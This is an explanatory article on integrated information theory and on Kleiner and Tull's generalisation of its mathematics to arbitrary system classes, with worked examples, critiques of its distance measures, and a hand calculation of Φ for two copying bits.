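# Category-theoretic and process-theoretic generalizations of integrated information theory

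## What integrated information theory claims, and why its mathematics was rewritten

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with various collaborators. It holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another. It includes a method for calculating, from a description of these causal links, which part of the system is conscious, how much, and in what way. "Conscious" means only that there is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like to see a blue sky. The calculation does not take intelligence or behaviour into account.

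*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory in full. The previous version, IIT 3.0, dates from 2014. Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull rebuilt it in a more abstract form that also applies to quantum systems and, in principle, to any physical theory with a few required ingredients.

### From experience to a number

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for it, whereas most scientific work on consciousness starts from the brain and looks for whatever accompanies experience. IIT's axioms are properties that every experience supposedly has. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate them with a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person (intrinsicality).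 It is this particular experience rather than any other (information). It comes as one whole, not as separate left and right halves (integration). It has definite limits, which leave out the wall behind the person's head (exclusion). It also has structure, with the body on the bed and the bed in the room (composition).

IIT then turns each axiom into a postulate, a requirement on physical systems. It takes physical existence to mean the power to make a difference and to be affected by one. A conscious system must therefore act on itself, in a specific way, as a whole, with definite borders and with internal structure. Albantakis and colleagues call this step, which is not a deduction, an inference to a good explanation. They leave open whether the axioms and their translation into postulates are sound and unique. Some axioms are also less secure than others. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues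 (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, accept exclusion as a reasonable assumption but point out that it is not obvious from introspection.

The mathematics then measures how far a given system meets the requirements. A small example makes its vocabulary easier to learn. Suppose three friends, Ann, Ben and Cara, each decide every evening whether to go to the pub, based only on who was there the evening before. Ann goes if Ben and Cara were both there, and otherwise stays at home. Tonight Ben and Cara are both at the pub.

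A *mechanism* is the part of a system whose present state acts as a constraint, here Ben and Cara tonight. A *purview* is the part whose past or future state the mechanism constrains, here Ann tomorrow. The *repertoire* is the probability distribution over the purview's states that the mechanism's state implies. Here, Ann goes with probability 1. If Ben and Cara had each tossed a coin to decide whether to go, the probability would have been 1/4. A repertoire can also cover past states. If Ann is at the pub tonight, then Ben and Cara must both have been there last night. If she is absent, the three other combinations of Ben's and Cara's attendance are equally likely.

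The quantity *φ* (small phi) measures how irreducible such a constraint is. Replacing Cara's influence on Ann with a coin toss lowers Ann's probability of going from 1 to 1/2. Replacing Ben's influence does the same, and replacing both lowers it to 1/4. φ is calculated from the replacement that changes Ann's probabilities least, so under the distance measure of IIT 3.0 the pair's φ over Ann's next evening is 1/2. This value is above zero because the pair constrains Ann in a way that neither member does alone. If Ann only ever copied Ben, replacing Cara's influence would change nothing and the pair's φ would be zero.

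*Φ* (capital phi) is the amount of consciousness that the theory assigns to a whole system. IIT 3.0 first collects the causes and effects of every mechanism, meaning each friend and each group of friends. It then replaces the influence of some friends on the others with coin tosses and measures how far the whole collection shifts. Φ is again the smallest shift that any such replacement produces. If Ben and Cara always ignore Ann, removing her influence on them changes nothing, so the trio's Φ is zero. In IIT 4.0, a separate quantity, φₛ, measures how irreducible the system is, and Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the components of its causal structure. In both versions, the structure represents the quality of the experience, or what it is like, and Φ represents its quantity.

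Overlapping groups of units compete, and only the most irreducible group counts as conscious. IIT calls the winner a *complex*. In one three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, two of the units score a φₛ of 0.17 and all three together score 0.13, so the pair is the complex and the trio, though integrated, is nothing for itself. (The pub serves only for the arithmetic. IIT does not regard groups of people as conscious.)

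Φ depends heavily on how a network's units are connected. Albantakis and colleagues compare a ring of six units, in which each copies its neighbour, with a lattice of six units that have different, overlapping connections. Φ is 7.65 for the ring and 11,452 for the lattice.

### The verdict on computers

The calculation depends on a device's wiring, not its behaviour, so two devices that do exactly the same thing can get different results. Albantakis and colleagues built three circuits, each with three binary units, that act like a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. All three step through the same cycle of eight overall states, but the first has a Φ of 21.01, the second has a Φ of 3.64, and the third is not a single complex.

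The theory's proponents conclude from this that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they behaved exactly as people do or faithfully simulated a human brain (Tononi and Koch, 2015, *Consciousness*). *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) develops the claim furthest, by analysing a basic stored-program computer as it simulates another small system. The computer was functionally equivalent to the system it simulated but did not replicate the experience that IIT assigns to that system, and this result did not depend on what the system computed. IIT therefore contradicts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

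The verdict usually rests on two grounds. The first is that a system scores zero if it is feed-forward, meaning that its parts can be ordered so that each influences only later ones. Since a feed-forward circuit can reproduce the input–output behaviour of any discrete system with loops, Albantakis and colleagues conclude that an unconscious system could in principle match any behaviour of a conscious one.

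That argument does not apply to an ordinary computer, which contains many loops because it reads from a memory that it also writes to. For real hardware, the theory relies on a different argument, that the machine splits into many small complexes. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a physical computer would likely not form one causal entity, whatever software it runs. A six-unit network in Albantakis and colleagues' paper is a small example. It consists of three tightly coupled pairs with weak links between them, and it splits along those links into three complexes, each with a low Φ.

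Neither ground depends on the computer being made of silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its causal structure were close enough to that of a natural brain. The theory denies that the computer as a whole has an experience resembling a human one, but "next to nothing" is not strictly zero, and it allows for the small complexes, each with some minimal experience of its own.

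### A universal theory with a narrow formal setting

IIT is supposed to apply to everything physical. Its mathematics does not. Albantakis and colleagues define a system as a finite set of units, each with a finite set of possible states, that all update together in discrete steps. A table, the transition probability matrix, lists the probability of every next state given every present state. The units must also satisfy *conditional independence*: once the present state *u* of the whole system is fixed, the next states of the individual units are statistically independent, so that

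p(u′ | u) = p(u′₁ | u) × p(u′₂ | u) × … × p(u′ₙ | u).

The dynamics are Markovian, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. In the worked examples of IIT 4.0, every unit is also binary.

These simplifications are ordinary in a model of a logic circuit but awkward in a theory of what consciousness is, because the world does not come divided into such units. Barrett (2014), in *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, made this objection using a photodiode, a simple light sensor. Earlier work on IIT had credited the photodiode with one bit of information, since it is either on or off. But the electrons in its wire fluctuate among many states, and a description of its electromagnetic field would give some other number. The result depends on the *grain*, meaning the units, states and time step that an outside observer chooses. This is a problem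 because the quantity is meant to belong to the system itself, so it should not depend on who is describing it.

Under IIT's exclusion postulate, the right grain is the one at which integrated information is highest, so it depends on the system and not on the observer. Barrett and colleagues object that nobody has investigated how to search for this grain, and that the search immediately runs into trouble because at many grains a system's future depends on its past as well as its present, which leaves the formulas without a definite value. This is true of brains at the grains modellers typically use. So far researchers have computed Φ only for toy networks of binary, memoryless units, never for a brain or any other real physical system. Albantakis and colleagues, who defend the theory, themselves ask whether a discrete, finite set of "atomic" units is compatible with current physics.

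This bears directly on the verdict about computers. The verdict concerns real machines, but the calculations behind it concern small idealised networks.

### Three assumptions behind "Boolean"

People often describe IIT as dealing with Boolean networks, named after the logic of true and false, and Findlay and colleagues build their computer from "simple Boolean units". This convenient word tends to combine three assumptions that can fail separately.

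IIT does not require binary units, which are either on or off. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull, 2021) reconstructs IIT 3.0 and allows each unit any finite set of states, such as the three positions of a switch, provided there is a distance between them. Continuous quantities, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, are harder to accommodate because the calculation starts by assuming that all states are equally likely, and no probability distribution can be uniform over an unbounded continuous range.

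A classical system is always in one definite configuration, and probabilities express only uncertainty about which one. This isn't always true of quantum systems. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, gives one of two results when measured, but its state before measurement need not correspond to either. The joint state of several qubits also may not break down into a separate state for each.

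*Discrete, memoryless updating.* The system changes in discrete time steps, and its state at each step depends only on its state at the previous one. These are separate conditions, since a system could run in continuous time without memory, or in discrete steps with memory.

| System | Two states per unit | Classical states | Discrete, memoryless updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocked network of logic gates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
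| Clocked network of three-position switches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qubits that evolve in single steps | Yes, on measurement | No | Yes |
| Membrane voltages in a brain | No | Yes | No |

A computer belongs in the first row only when it is described the way its designers describe it, in 0s and 1s. The voltages in its transistors vary continuously, so treating them as 0s and 1s already involves choosing a grain.

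### How the reconstruction came about

In February 2014, Barrett published an early paper calling for a version of IIT suited to physics. Modern physics describes the world in terms of continuous fields, so Barrett proposed that consciousness arises from information intrinsic to such fields, in practice the electromagnetic field. Barrett asked for a measure that would work on these fields but did not supply one.

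The first detailed extension, *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory* (Zanardi, Tomka and Venuti, June 2018), replaced the network of classical units with a network of quantum systems, and the probability distributions with density matrices, which describe quantum states that may be partly random. It dropped classical states, and conditional independence with them, but kept discrete one-step updating. Zanardi and his colleagues wanted a tool for studying quantum information processing and phases of matter, not an explanation of consciousness by quantum effects. They also stressed that other quantum versions were possible, so conclusions drawn from theirs may not hold for others.

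Kleiner and Tull asked what the classical and quantum calculations had in common. Tull presented the project at a conference in Oxford in September 2019, and the abstract, *Generalised integrated information theories*, describes the aim as a mapping from a theory of physics to a theory of conscious experience. Two preprints followed in February 2020. The main one, *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, separates the algorithm of IIT 3.0 from the systems on which Tononi's group had defined it. The algorithm produces a *generalised IIT* from any class of systems, together with a specification of how the present state of one part constrains the past and future of another. IIT 3.0 and the quantum theory of Zanardi and colleagues are both special cases.

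The companion paper, *Integrated Information in Process Theories* (Tull and Kleiner, 2020), shows how to get those inputs from a process theory, a general mathematical account of physical systems and processes that can be composed in sequence or side by side. Both papers appeared in journals in 2021, the companion with the added subtitle *Towards Categorical IIT* (Tull and Kleiner, 2021).

Kleiner and Tull rewrote the mathematics of IIT because the usual presentation, through examples and commentary, hid the theory's structure and made it hard to criticise, and because the existing definition covered only fairly simple classical systems. They said that they neither motivate nor criticise IIT's structures as a model of consciousness. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (Albantakis, Prentner and Durham, 2023), which came from within Tononi's circle, later addressed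 the quantum case too. The continuous-field version that Barrett asked for does not yet exist.

Separating the algorithm from its original setting lets researchers ask which parts of IIT hold for any physical theory given as input, and which resulted from using small classical networks. They can also ask which of IIT's conclusions about computers would change under a different formalism.

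## Supplying the inputs: systems, cuts, repertoires and experience spaces

*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* opens by defining the two inputs that a generalised IIT needs, which are a class of systems and a specification of causes and effects. The definitions are so general that probability, noise and even causation enter only with the specific choices that give IIT 3.0.

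### Systems and cuts

A *system class*, written Sys, is a collection of systems. Every system S in it has:

- a set St(S) of states;
- for each state s, a set Subₛ(S) of subsystems, which are themselves members of Sys, and a state s|M for each subsystem M;
- a set D(S) of decompositions, or ways of dividing the system, including a trivial one, written 1, that leaves it whole;
- for each decomposition z, a cut system Sᶻ, also a member of Sys, and for each state s a cut state sᶻ.

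Sys must also contain an empty system I, which is a subsystem of every system. Finally, there must be bijections (one-to-one matchings) between Subₛ(S) and Subₜ(S), the subsystems of S in any two states s and t, and between the subsystems of S and those of each cut version Sᶻ. The algorithm compares a system with its cut versions part by part, so every part needs a counterpart. Kleiner and Tull also assume that the number of subsystems is finite.

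In IIT 3.0, a system consists of units S₁, …, Sₙ and a *transition operator* T. Each unit has a finite set of states with a distance between them. A state of the whole system lists one state for each unit, so St(S) = St(S₁) × … × St(Sₙ), and the distance between two such lists is the sum of the distances unit by unit. T turns each present state into a probability distribution over next states. It must satisfy conditional independence, here written, for each state s, as

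T(s) = T₁(s) × T₂(s) × … × Tₙ(s),

where Tᵢ(s) is the distribution over the next state of unit i. Kleiner and Tull print this condition for every probability distribution over present states, which is too strong. Two units that simply keep their states would violate it, because a fifty-fifty mixture of "both on" and "both off" stays perfectly correlated. IIT 3.0 needs the condition only for definite states.

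The subsystems are all the subsets of the units, so a system of n units has 2ⁿ of them, including the empty one. To find how a subsystem evolves on its own, IIT 3.0 holds the units outside it at their present states. In the pub example, Ann goes tomorrow if Ben and Cara are both there tonight, and Cara is there. Within the subsystem of Ann and Ben, Ann therefore copies Ben. If Cara had stayed at home, Ann would never go. Ann and Ben thus form a different system depending on where Cara is, which is why the definition lets subsystems depend on the state.

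A cut replaces outside influence with noise instead. IIT 3.0 divides the units into a set M and the remaining units, Mᶜ, and removes the influence of Mᶜ on M. Each unit in Mᶜ keeps its old rule. For a unit i in M, the new rule is

Tᵢᶻ(s) = the average of Tᵢ(s_M, v) over all states v of Mᶜ,

where s_M is the part of s that concerns M. Unit i still responds to the units in M, but it receives random input from everything else. Conditional independence then lets the theory multiply the new rules of the separate units into a new operator for the whole system. This is a directed cut, because M continues to influence Mᶜ. (Kleiner and Tull's companion paper uses symmetric cuts.)

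The trivial decomposition is the pair (N, ∅), where N is the set of all units and ∅ is the empty set. The reversed pair, (∅, N), also leaves every unit's rule unchanged. If it counted as a nontrivial cut, the smallest change produced by any cut would always be zero, and so would every system's Φ. The definition does not explicitly exclude (∅, N), but anyone who runs the algorithm has to.

### Units with more than two states

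These definitions do not fix the number of states per unit, but for years PyPhi, the Python package that Tononi's group wrote to calculate Φ, accepted only binary units for simplicity and speed. Gomez, Mayner and colleagues (2020) extended it to multi-valued units in *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements*.

They tested the extension on ten classes of random deterministic networks, with 1,000 networks in each class and between two and eight states per unit. For a fixed number of units, more states per unit gave a higher average Φ. More units of the same kind also raised the average. The total number of states predicted Φ poorly, and some classes with a larger state space had a lower Φ than classes with a smaller one.

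The extended software also requires the number of states in each unit as an input, because the transition table does not determine it. A table with 16 overall states could describe four binary units or two units with four states each. Gomez and colleagues analysed the same tables under both readings and found that the Φ values were correlated but not identical. In the language of system classes, the two readings have the same overall states and dynamics but different subsystems and decompositions, so the division into units must be specified in addition to the dynamics.

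Translating a system into binary units can also change the result. Gomez and colleagues tested this on a published model of how the tumour-suppressing protein p53 interacts with its regulator Mdm2. The model gives p53 three levels and two other variables two levels each, for a total of 12 states. The standard translation represents p53 by two binary units, which gives 16 states, but it does not specify which states follow the four extra ones. There are 65,536 ways to define those transitions. Two newer methods produce complete transition tables, but neither reproduced the original model's Φ and causal structure.

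### Experience spaces

The outputs of the algorithm, and the building blocks from which it assembles them, belong to *experience spaces*. An experience space is a set E in which every element e has an intensity ‖e‖, every pair of elements has a distance d(e, f), and any element can be rescaled by a non-negative number r to give r·e. Intensities and distances are numbers that are never negative. The rescaling must obey three rules:

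‖r·e‖ = r‖e‖,  r·(q·e) = (rq)·e,  1·e = e.

Doubling an experience thus doubles its intensity, and doubling it twice is the same as multiplying it by four.

IIT 3.0 builds its experience spaces out of an ordinary *metric space* X, a set with a well-behaved distance. An element is a pair (x, r), which stands for the content x at intensity r. Rescaling multiplies r and leaves x alone. The distance is

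d((x, r), (y, q)) = r × d(x, y).

The contents x and y are probability distributions over the system's states, and d(x, y) is the *earth mover's distance* between them. With each distribution pictured as heaps of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. If Ann's probability of going to the pub changes from 1 to 1/2, half the earth moves one step, so the distance is 1/2. The factor r gives components with a high φ more weight when the algorithm compares collections of them.

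Kleiner and Tull point out that the distance in an experience space need not be a metric. The one in IIT 3.0 is not. A metric must be symmetric, but if x and y are one unit apart, the distance from (x, 1/2) to (y, 1/4) is 1/2 and the distance back is 1/4. A metric gives distance zero only to identical points, but (x, 1) and (x, 1/100) are at distance zero because they have the same content. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, also fails. The distances from (x, 1) to (x, 0) and from (x, 0) to (y, 1) are both zero, but the distance from (x, 1) to (y, 1) is 1.

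An experience with several components belongs to a *product* of experience spaces. For two spaces E and F, the product consists of pairs (e, f), with

d((e, f), (e′, f′)) = d(e, e′) + d(f, f′),  ‖(e, f)‖ = max(‖e‖, ‖f‖),  r·(e, f) = (r·e, r·f).

The distance is the sum of the component distances, and the intensity is the maximum of the component intensities. Taking the maximum suits IIT 3.0, where a concept pairs a cause with an effect and both have the same φ, because a sum would count that φ twice.

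### Repertoires

The last input specifies how each part of a system constrains the others. Kleiner and Tull first define a decomposition of an element e of an experience space. It assigns an element ē(z) to every way z of dividing something, with ē(1) = e for the trivial division. The definition does not otherwise restrict how e and ē(z) are related.

A *cause-effect repertoire* for a system S then consists of an experience space PE(S), whose elements they call proto-experiences, and two elements of it for every state s, mechanism M and purview P:

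causₛ(M, P) and effₛ(M, P).

Each of the two comes with a decomposition over D(M) × D(P), the set of ways to divide the mechanism and the purview at once. A theory needs such a repertoire for every system in the class. A system must also share its space of proto-experiences with its cut versions, PE(S) = PE(Sᶻ), so that the algorithm can measure distances between them. Kleiner and Tull call this complete specification a cause-effect structure, a phrase that Tononi's group uses for the output of the calculation.

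IIT 3.0 calculates the effect repertoire one unit at a time. For a single unit Pᵢ of the purview, it sets the mechanism to its present state, randomises all other units, and reads off what Pᵢ does next:

eff′ₛ(M, Pᵢ) = the average of Tᵢ(s_M, v) over all states v of Mᶜ.

For a larger purview it multiplies the results:

eff′ₛ(M, P) = the product of eff′ₛ(M, Pᵢ) over all units Pᵢ in P.

The product matters when units share an input. Suppose Ann and Ben both copy Cara, and Cara is outside the mechanism. If one coin toss replaces Cara, Ann and Ben will either both go or both stay at home. IIT 3.0 in effect gives each of them a separate coin, so all four combinations have probability 1/4. These extra coins are called *virtual elements*. They remove a correlation that comes from Cara rather than the mechanism, and they make the calculation faster. Zanardi and colleagues' quantum version does not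 use them.

The cause repertoire runs the reasoning backwards. For a single unit Mᵢ of the mechanism and a possible past state x of the purview,

caus′ₛ(Mᵢ, P)[x] = λ × the probability that Mᵢ reaches its present state if the purview was in x and all other units were random.

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If Ann is at home tonight, the four combinations of Ben's and Cara's attendance last night would have led to her being at home with probabilities 1, 1, 1 and 0, so λ is 1/3. For a mechanism with several units, IIT 3.0 multiplies the single units' distributions and normalises again. Sometimes no past state could have led to the present one, for instance if Cara is at the pub although her rule is never to go. The theory then gives the cause repertoire intensity zero, so it is left out of all later comparisons.

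These distributions cover only the purview. To place them all in one space, IIT 3.0 multiplies each by the repertoire that an empty mechanism has over the remaining units, and gives the result intensity 1:

effₛ(M, P) = eff′ₛ(M, P) × eff′ₛ(∅, Pᶜ),

and likewise for causes. To decompose a repertoire, it splits the mechanism into M₁ and M₂ and the purview into P₁ and P₂, and lets each half of the mechanism constrain only its own half of the purview:

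eff′ₛ(M₁, P₁) × eff′ₛ(M₂, P₂) × eff′ₛ(∅, Pᶜ).

In the pub example, replacing Cara's influence on Ann with a coin toss is one such split, pairing Ben with Ann and Cara with nothing. The halves may therefore be empty here. If the mechanism and the purview have one unit each, the only way to separate them is to pair each with nothing. But the split that puts the whole mechanism and the whole purview in the second half must be excluded, because it changes nothing and would make every φ zero.

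### The dispute over arbitrary distances

Every φ and every Φ is a distance, so these values are only as objective as the choice of distance. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) object that nothing singles out one distance as the right one. If equally good formulas give different values, Φ cannot be a property of the system itself, as mass and charge are.

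Part of the problem is how to measure the distance between states. For binary units, IIT 3.0 uses the *Hamming distance*, the number of units that differ. Barrett and Mediano note that units with more than two states allow several rules, such as adding up the differences (L1), taking the straight-line distance (L2) or taking only the largest difference (L∞). These rules can rank distances differently. For two units with states 0 to 3, the state (2, 2) is further from (0, 0) than (3, 0) is by L1 (4 against 3), but closer by L2 (about 2.8 against 3) and L∞ (2 against 3).

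Kleiner and Tull's version of IIT 3.0 adds up the units' distances, as L1 does, but doesn't specify the distance between the states of each unit. Often there is no obvious choice. For example, Gomez and colleagues mention models in which a neuron's three states are low firing, high firing and bursting. It is unclear whether bursting is one step or two from low firing.

Comparing probability distributions raises the same difficulty. Suppose that a mechanism guarantees that Ann and Ben will both go to the pub. One cut turns their decisions into independent coin tosses. Another leaves Ben certain to go but lowers Ann's probability to 1/10. The earth mover's distances from the original distribution are 1 and 0.9, so the second cut does less damage. *Total variation*, a common alternative, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It yields 0.75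 and 0.9, so by this measure the first cut does less. The choice of distance therefore changes both the value of φ and which cut counts as the weakest link.

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) counted seven ways to compare distributions, which combine with other choices in the formula to give hundreds of possible measures of integration. Requiring a few attractive properties reduced these to a handful. This suggests that the choice is more constrained than it looks, although the properties researchers find attractive may have nothing to do with consciousness. IIT 4.0 has since replaced the earth mover's distance with a measure that Albantakis and colleagues derive from requirements based on the theory's postulates. The 2026 critique by Barrett and colleagues no longer lists the metric among the theory's main problems.

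### Felt similarity as a standard

Kleiner and Tull accept that the choice of distance changes the results for both the quality and the quantity of experience. They see this as more a philosophical problem than a technical one, because we lack a reason to prefer one distance. They suggest that the distance between two elements of an experience space should reflect how similar the two experiences feel to the subject, which they say is feasible for colours. If this worked in general, facts about experience rather than the theorist's taste would determine the distance.

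IIT 3.0 itself does not meet this standard. It assigns zero distance between a vivid experience and a faint one with the same content, although the two feel different. The distance also depends on which of the two experiences comes first in the formula. One could design a better distance, but a theory that used it would no longer be IIT 3.0.

The colour example comes from *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner, 2019), which treats the colour spaces of colour science as experience spaces. People can judge whether one pair of colours looks more different than another pair, and colour scientists represent these judgements as distances. But Kleiner acknowledges in a footnote that only the order of the distances, not their numerical values, can be compared between subjects. The algorithm needs the values because it adds distances. Suppose that one cut shifts two equally weighted components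 by 3 each and another shifts a single component by 5. The totals are 6 and 5, so the second cut is weaker. Squaring every distance preserves their order, but the totals become 18 and 25, which makes the first cut weaker. Further conditions might rule out squaring, such as requiring distances along a line of colours to add up, but someone would then have to show that experience obeys them.

Kleiner also asks why IIT describes the elements of experience by pairs of probability distributions, and whether this description means anything in terms of experience. This is a serious gap in the reply, because subjects can compare red with orange but have never compared two distributions over the states of their own neurons.

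Kleiner's later work is harder on the idea. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, propose a test for whether a mathematical structure really belongs to experience. There must be some aspect of the experience that changes exactly when a variation fails to preserve the structure. Relative similarity passes. If someone looks at three colour chips, one of them a fixed reference, the first of the other two may look less similar to the reference than the second. Swapping these two colours reverses the order, and the feeling of "less similar" reverses with it. (They assume here that such judgements are transitive, and call this an empirical question.)

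Kleiner and Ludwig give two reasons why a metric fails the test. The first is that mathematicians construct the real numbers from infinite sequences of fractions, which do not seem to be aspects of any experience. This reason is not very strong, since physicists also use real numbers for the length of a table without supposing that the table contains sequences of fractions. The second is that people experience colours as more or less similar, but not as a particular number of units apart. This objection would apply even if the distances were whole numbers. It rests on introspection, and Kleiner and Ludwig express it as a doubt, but it is hard to think of a counterexample. They conclude that a metric can only be an auxiliary tool.

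Felt similarity can therefore rule out distances that put experiences in the wrong order, but it does not determine a unique distance. It also requires a subject who can report which experiences feel similar. Because a computer's consciousness is itself in dispute, a theorist has no such reports to rely on and would have to apply a distance that fits human beings.

The general definition also leaves the unit of distance open. Multiplying every earth mover's distance in IIT 3.0 by a constant C multiplies each φ by C and Φ by C², because the comparison of whole systems weights distances by φ. This does no harm as long as C is the same for all systems. But the general definition only requires a system and its cut versions to share a space, so a theorist could use a larger C for one subsystem than for another, which could change which of them is identified as conscious. IIT 3.0 avoids this by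 applying the same procedure to all systems.

### The missing link to the axioms

IIT's proponents defend its formulas by appealing to the theory's axioms, but the general definition does not include these axioms. Kleiner and Tull say their goal was "simply to recover IIT 3.0", and they included only what the algorithm needs to run.

An intentionally absurd theory shows how much this leaves open. Its systems are stones, each with its weight w as its state and a single cut version. Every repertoire of an intact stone is the point 0 on a number line, and it moves to the point w when the stone is divided or cut, except that repertoires involving the empty system stay at 0. These inputs satisfy the definitions, and the algorithm assigns more consciousness to heavier stones. The words "cause" and "effect" are only labels here, since the theory doesn't describe what a stone does to itself or to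 anything else.

Some of the axioms do have a counterpart in the algorithm. It collects the contributions of all parts, finds the weakest cut and keeps only the most integrated candidate, which loosely matches composition, integration and exclusion. But only the repertoires could express intrinsicality, the requirement that a conscious system act on itself. Tononi's group designed the repertoires of IIT 3.0 to express it, but in a generalised IIT the theorist has to choose repertoires that do so.

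Barrett and Mediano, who are critics of IIT, ask that no alternative formula for Φ be consistent with the axioms. Barrett and colleagues repeat in 2026 that even a repaired algorithm would need a proof that it is the only one. Kleiner and Tull's definitions make it easy to write down alternatives, but they provide no way to check whether an alternative respects the axioms. To check that, someone would have to restate the axioms as mathematical conditions on systems, cuts and repertoires. Until then, the claim that IIT's formula is the only possible one is too vague to prove or refute.

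## Running the algorithm by hand on two bits

Once a theorist has chosen the systems, cuts and repertoires, Kleiner and Tull's algorithm completes the calculation. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* sets out the algorithm in Definitions 8 to 11. It performs much the same operation twice, first on the parts of a system and then on the whole system.

Two bits, A and B, that copy each other are enough to show every step of the algorithm. At each time step, each bit takes the other's previous state. Both are now in state 1, so both will stay there. The figures for this example come from applying the definitions by hand with the inputs of IIT 3.0, not from a published table.

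### Integration levels and cores

Definition 8 starts with an element e of an experience space and its decomposed versions ē(z). The *integration level* of e is the smallest distance between e and any of these versions:

φ(e) = the minimum of d(e, ē(z)) over all decompositions z except the trivial one, 1.

The *integration scaling* of e keeps its content but sets its intensity to this level:

ι(e) = φ(e)·ê,

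where ê is e rescaled to intensity 1. (An element with intensity zero stays as it is.) For a pair of elements, such as a cause and an effect, both receive the smaller of the two levels. A mechanism with a strong effect but no cause therefore scores zero.

Under Definition 9, the *core* of a collection of candidates is the one with the highest integration level. The definition has no rule for breaking ties.

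### The concepts of the two bits

The first candidate is the effect of A on B. Since A is 1, B will be 1 with certainty. The only way to separate the two is to replace A's influence with a coin toss, which lowers the probability that B will be 1 to 1/2. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions is 1/2, and so is the integration level.

A's next state depends only on B, so A's current state gives no information about it, and the purview that contains only A has level zero. The purview that contains both bits also has level zero, because one can pair A with B's next state and pair A's next state with nothing without changing the repertoire. The *core effect* of A is thus B.

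A can be 1 now only if B was 1 before, so the *core cause* of A is also B, again with level 1/2. The *concept* of A is the pair of its cause and effect repertoires, each with intensity 1/2. In both, B is certainly 1 and A is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The concept of B is the same with A and B swapped.

The two bits together form a third mechanism. It fixes the next state of both bits, which neither bit does alone. But it is reducible, because the result is the same if A constrains only B and B constrains only A. The pair's φ is zero, so it adds no concept.

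A combination of units can have a concept of its own when its members jointly determine something. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the software of that name, analyses a network of three logic gates in which A computes the OR of the other two, B the AND and C the XOR. When A is on and the others are off, six of the seven possible mechanisms have a concept, including all three gates together, and only the pair of A and C has none. The network's Φ in this state is 1.92.

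### From concepts to Φ

The *Q-shape* collects the concepts of all the subsystems. For two bits it has four entries, for A, B, the pair and the empty system, but the last two have intensity zero. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the original presentation of IIT 3.0, leave such mechanisms out. Kleiner and Tull keep them in because they have no effect on the result. The distance between the Q-shapes of an intact and a cut system is the sum, over all mechanisms M, of

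φ(M) × (the distance between M's two causes + the distance between M's two effects),

where φ(M) belongs to the intact system. A mechanism whose φ is zero therefore contributes nothing. (The preprint's appendix prints "non-zero" at this point, which is a slip.)

There are two possible directed cuts. The first replaces B's influence on A with a coin toss, so A becomes random while B still copies A. A keeps its effect on B but loses its cause, because its present state no longer carries any information about the past. B keeps its cause but loses its effect. Each concept needs both a cause and an effect, so both now have a φ of zero.

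For A, the distance between the old and new causes is 1/2 and the distance between the effects is 0. With a weight of 1/2, A contributes 1/2 × (1/2 + 0) = 1/4. B contributes the same amount through its effect, so the cut moves the Q-shape by 1/2 in total. By symmetry, the cut in the other direction does the same, so the integration level of the Q-shape is 1/2.

Definition 10 compares this level with those of the other subsystems. For A on its own, IIT 3.0 holds B at 1, and A then becomes 1 whatever its previous state. A has no influence on itself and no concept, so its level is zero. B's level is also zero. The core is therefore the pair of bits, which Kleiner and Tull call the *major complex*, and the system's experience is the pair's Q-shape rescaled to intensity 1/2. The rescaling changes nothing here because the intensity of a Q-shape is that of its strongest concept, which is already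 1/2.

Definition 11 combines these steps into a theory that maps every system S to a space E(S) of possible experiences and every state s of S to one experience E(S, s) in that space. The *quantity* of experience is its intensity, Φ(S, s) = ‖E(S, s)‖, and the *quality* is the same experience rescaled to intensity 1. The definition also assumes that the experience space of a major complex embeds in the space of the larger system, so that the complex's experience can be placed there. Kleiner and Tull expect this to hold in most cases.

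For the copying bits, all four states have a Φ of 1/2, but they differ in quality. If only B changes from 1 to 0, only the concept of B changes, and the distance between the two experiences is 1. If both bits change, the distance is 2. If distance represents felt difference, the theory implies that the state with both bits at 1 feels twice as different from the state with both at 0 as from a state with one of each.

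The exact calculation soon becomes impractical for larger systems. Mayner and colleagues give its running time for n binary units as proportional to n × 53ⁿ, so each added unit multiplies the running time by more than 53.

### A cut that cuts nothing

The calculation above used two cuts, but the definition gives four decompositions of the two bits: ({A, B}, ∅), ({A}, {B}), ({B}, {A}) and (∅, {A, B}). The last cuts nothing because its first set, which receives the noise, is empty.

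Definition 8 nevertheless excludes only the trivial decomposition, ({A, B}, ∅), so, read literally, it gives every system a Φ of zero. The journal version of *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* has the same wording as the preprint.

Excluding both pairs that have an empty part is a better fix than treating the pairs as unordered. Ignoring order would make (∅, {A, B}) the same as the trivial decomposition, but it would also make ({A}, {B}) the same as ({B}, {A}), even though the cut rule gives them different results.

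After that repair, a single unit has no cuts left, and neither does the empty system, whose only cut was the trivial one. A minimum over no cuts is undefined, and the usual mathematical convention of setting it to infinity would make the empty system the major complex of everything. The definition should therefore also set the integration level to zero for any system with no cuts left.

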